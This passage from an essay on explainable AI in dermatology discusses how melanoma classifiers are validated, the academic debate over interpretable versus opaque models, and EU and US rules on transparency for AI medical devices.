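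Validation can also provide some information about an individual patient. Heinlein and colleagues sorted the test lesions into five levels of the model's confidence. For the 240 lesions at the lowest level, the model's balanced accuracy was 53%, close to chance and below the dermatologists' 62%. For the 232 at the highest level, it was 98%, and the dermatologists' was 93%. If new data confirmed this pattern, a dermatologist could use the confidence level to decide when to ignore the model. She would need to see low confidence as clearly as high confidence, because Asan and co-authors found in their experiment that clinicians relied too much on AI that displayed a high score.

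However, validation covers only the conditions under which researchers take the pictures. In this study, they told dermatologists to avoid known artefacts such as skin markings, so the results cannot show whether ink would cause ADAE to make errors. A confidence level also gives a dermatologist no reason to change her mind about a particular mole. If she sees a harmless nevus and the model returns "melanoma" with high confidence, she knows how often the model is right but not what in the image might have led to that result. Heinlein and colleagues themselves call the lack of explainability a shortcoming.

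Chanda and colleagues make a similar argument in reply to Ghassemi and colleagues. They agree that thorough validation is important, but argue that users also need explanations that close the interpretability gap, so that their trust is justified and their diagnoses improve. Their first experiment only partly supports this, because explanations raised trust and confidence without significantly improving accuracy. The argument for checkable reasons therefore depends more on clinicians being able to question a diagnosis than on proven gains in accuracy.

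### The argument over "lethal prejudice"

The philosopher Alex John London makes a stronger objection to requiring explanations. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Patients mainly want a treatment that works. Preferring an interpretable model to a more accurate black box (a model whose workings users cannot follow) puts them at risk. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of some compensating benefit.

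Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with drugs is a good argument against banning opaque models. But they think interpretable models can still have advantages, because a model benefits patients only through what clinicians do with its output. Suppose dermatologists diagnose 75% of lesions correctly on their own, an opaque model diagnoses 85% and an interpretable model 82%. If they follow the opaque model for a random half of their patients and the interpretable model for all of them, they will be right 80% of the time with the opaque model and 82% with the interpretable one, even though the interpretable model is less accurate. Even if clinicians' reluctance to follow opaque models were a prejudice, it would give designers a reason to build models that clinicians will use.

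Experiments so far suggest that clinicians are not this reluctant. In Chanda and colleagues' reader study, adding an explanation raised clinicians' agreement with the system by only 2.4 points, far less than in the example. Volunteers in an experiment may be more willing to follow an AI system than doctors responsible for real patients, but over-reliance on unexplained advice is at least as well documented as refusal to use it.

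Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretable models but not heatmaps. They object that post-hoc methods only approximate the model, leave out much of what matters and often have no clear audience. They also distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached its judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. If a physician disagrees with an AI that rates a breast scan as high-risk, seeing which features influenced the rating gives her little reason to change her mind.

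A named feature can come closer to justifying a diagnosis. "Blue-white veil" counts in favour of melanoma because dermatologists have compared veils with laboratory diagnoses, and the dermatologist can look for the veil herself. But naming the veil helps justify the model's diagnosis only if the model's veil score responds to veils and its diagnosis depends on that score.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also favours interpretable models, but for practical reasons. He considers opacity a problem only when it stops a model from working reliably on new patients or stops clinicians and the model from making good decisions together. He compares post-hoc explanation, reliabilism (the view that a good track record is enough to justify trust) and models that are interpretable by design, and finds the last most promising. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* similarly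 sees a strong argument for built-in explanations where performance is comparable, while keeping post-hoc methods for auditing the black boxes already in use.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies many AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk. Providers of these devices will have to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's performance and limitations, how it keeps logs and how people should oversee it. Under Article 14, providers must also enable the people who oversee the system to stay aware of automation bias and override the output.

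The Act does not prescribe heatmaps, concepts or any other method, so a provider could meet such duties in several ways. It gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that this right does not apply to medical devices.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the start date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission may also limit duties under the Act that duplicate those in medical device law, which already applies.

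One reason for the delay is that developers still lack the technical standards they need. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Companies therefore have little official guidance on what "sufficiently transparent" means in detail for a melanoma classifier.

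The 2028 date may not be final either. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of medical device law, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has backed it with changes. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members have a commercial interest in testing requirements, but the warning shows that the rules are still being negotiated.

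### Does the GDPR give a right to an explanation?

Researchers often justify work on explanations by saying that European law requires them. Chanda and colleagues write that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires all algorithm-based decisions to be interpretable by end users. Heinlein and colleagues write that EU transparency standards require explainability.

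*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* interprets the law more narrowly, concluding that there is no universal right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision. The GDPR imposes transparency duties on certain forms of automated decision-making. Where these duties apply, the organisation must provide meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences, but it need not reveal the model's full inner workings or use a particular explanation method.

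The narrower reading fits dermatology better, because a dermatologist usually considers the software's output and then makes her own diagnosis rather than leaving the decision to a machine. The GDPR's rights also belong to the patient, whose data the system processes, whereas the end user in Chanda and colleagues' experiments is the doctor. An explanation in dermoscopic terms might help the doctor but make no sense to the patient.

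### US rules for imaging software

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. Adding a heatmap or a list of concepts to a melanoma classifier therefore does not exempt it from oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021 and for transparency in June 2024. These encourage developers to tell users about a product's intended use, limitations, performance in different patient groups and the data behind it. The 2024 principles also call for information about how the model works, where appropriate. Neither set is binding, although *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that they increasingly shape what regulators expect.

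Most of this information describes the product as a whole, so a company can supply it in a manual. It would help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but it would not help a dermatologist understand why the software labelled a particular mole "melanoma".

### Two products for skin cancer

Winkler, Fink and colleagues found that ink marks caused false alarms in Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial network from the German company FotoFinder. Allen and colleagues describe a prospective study of the same product. Dermatologists examined patients without AI, estimated the probability that each lesion was malignant and decided whether to leave it, check it again later or remove it. They could revise these decisions after seeing the AI's results. Sensitivity and specificity improved, and unnecessary removals of harmless moles fell by 19.2%.

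The two findings can both be true, because a product can help on average and still fail on photographs with ink. For a known fault like this one, an instruction to photograph the lesion before marking the skin is more useful than a heatmap, if dermatologists follow it.

In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device for primary-care doctors that shines light on a lesion and analyses how the tissue scatters it. The screen shows either "monitor" or "investigate further", with a score from 1 to 10 for the second result. The device does not use a photograph, so it has no image to overlay with a heatmap, and it does not name dermoscopic features.
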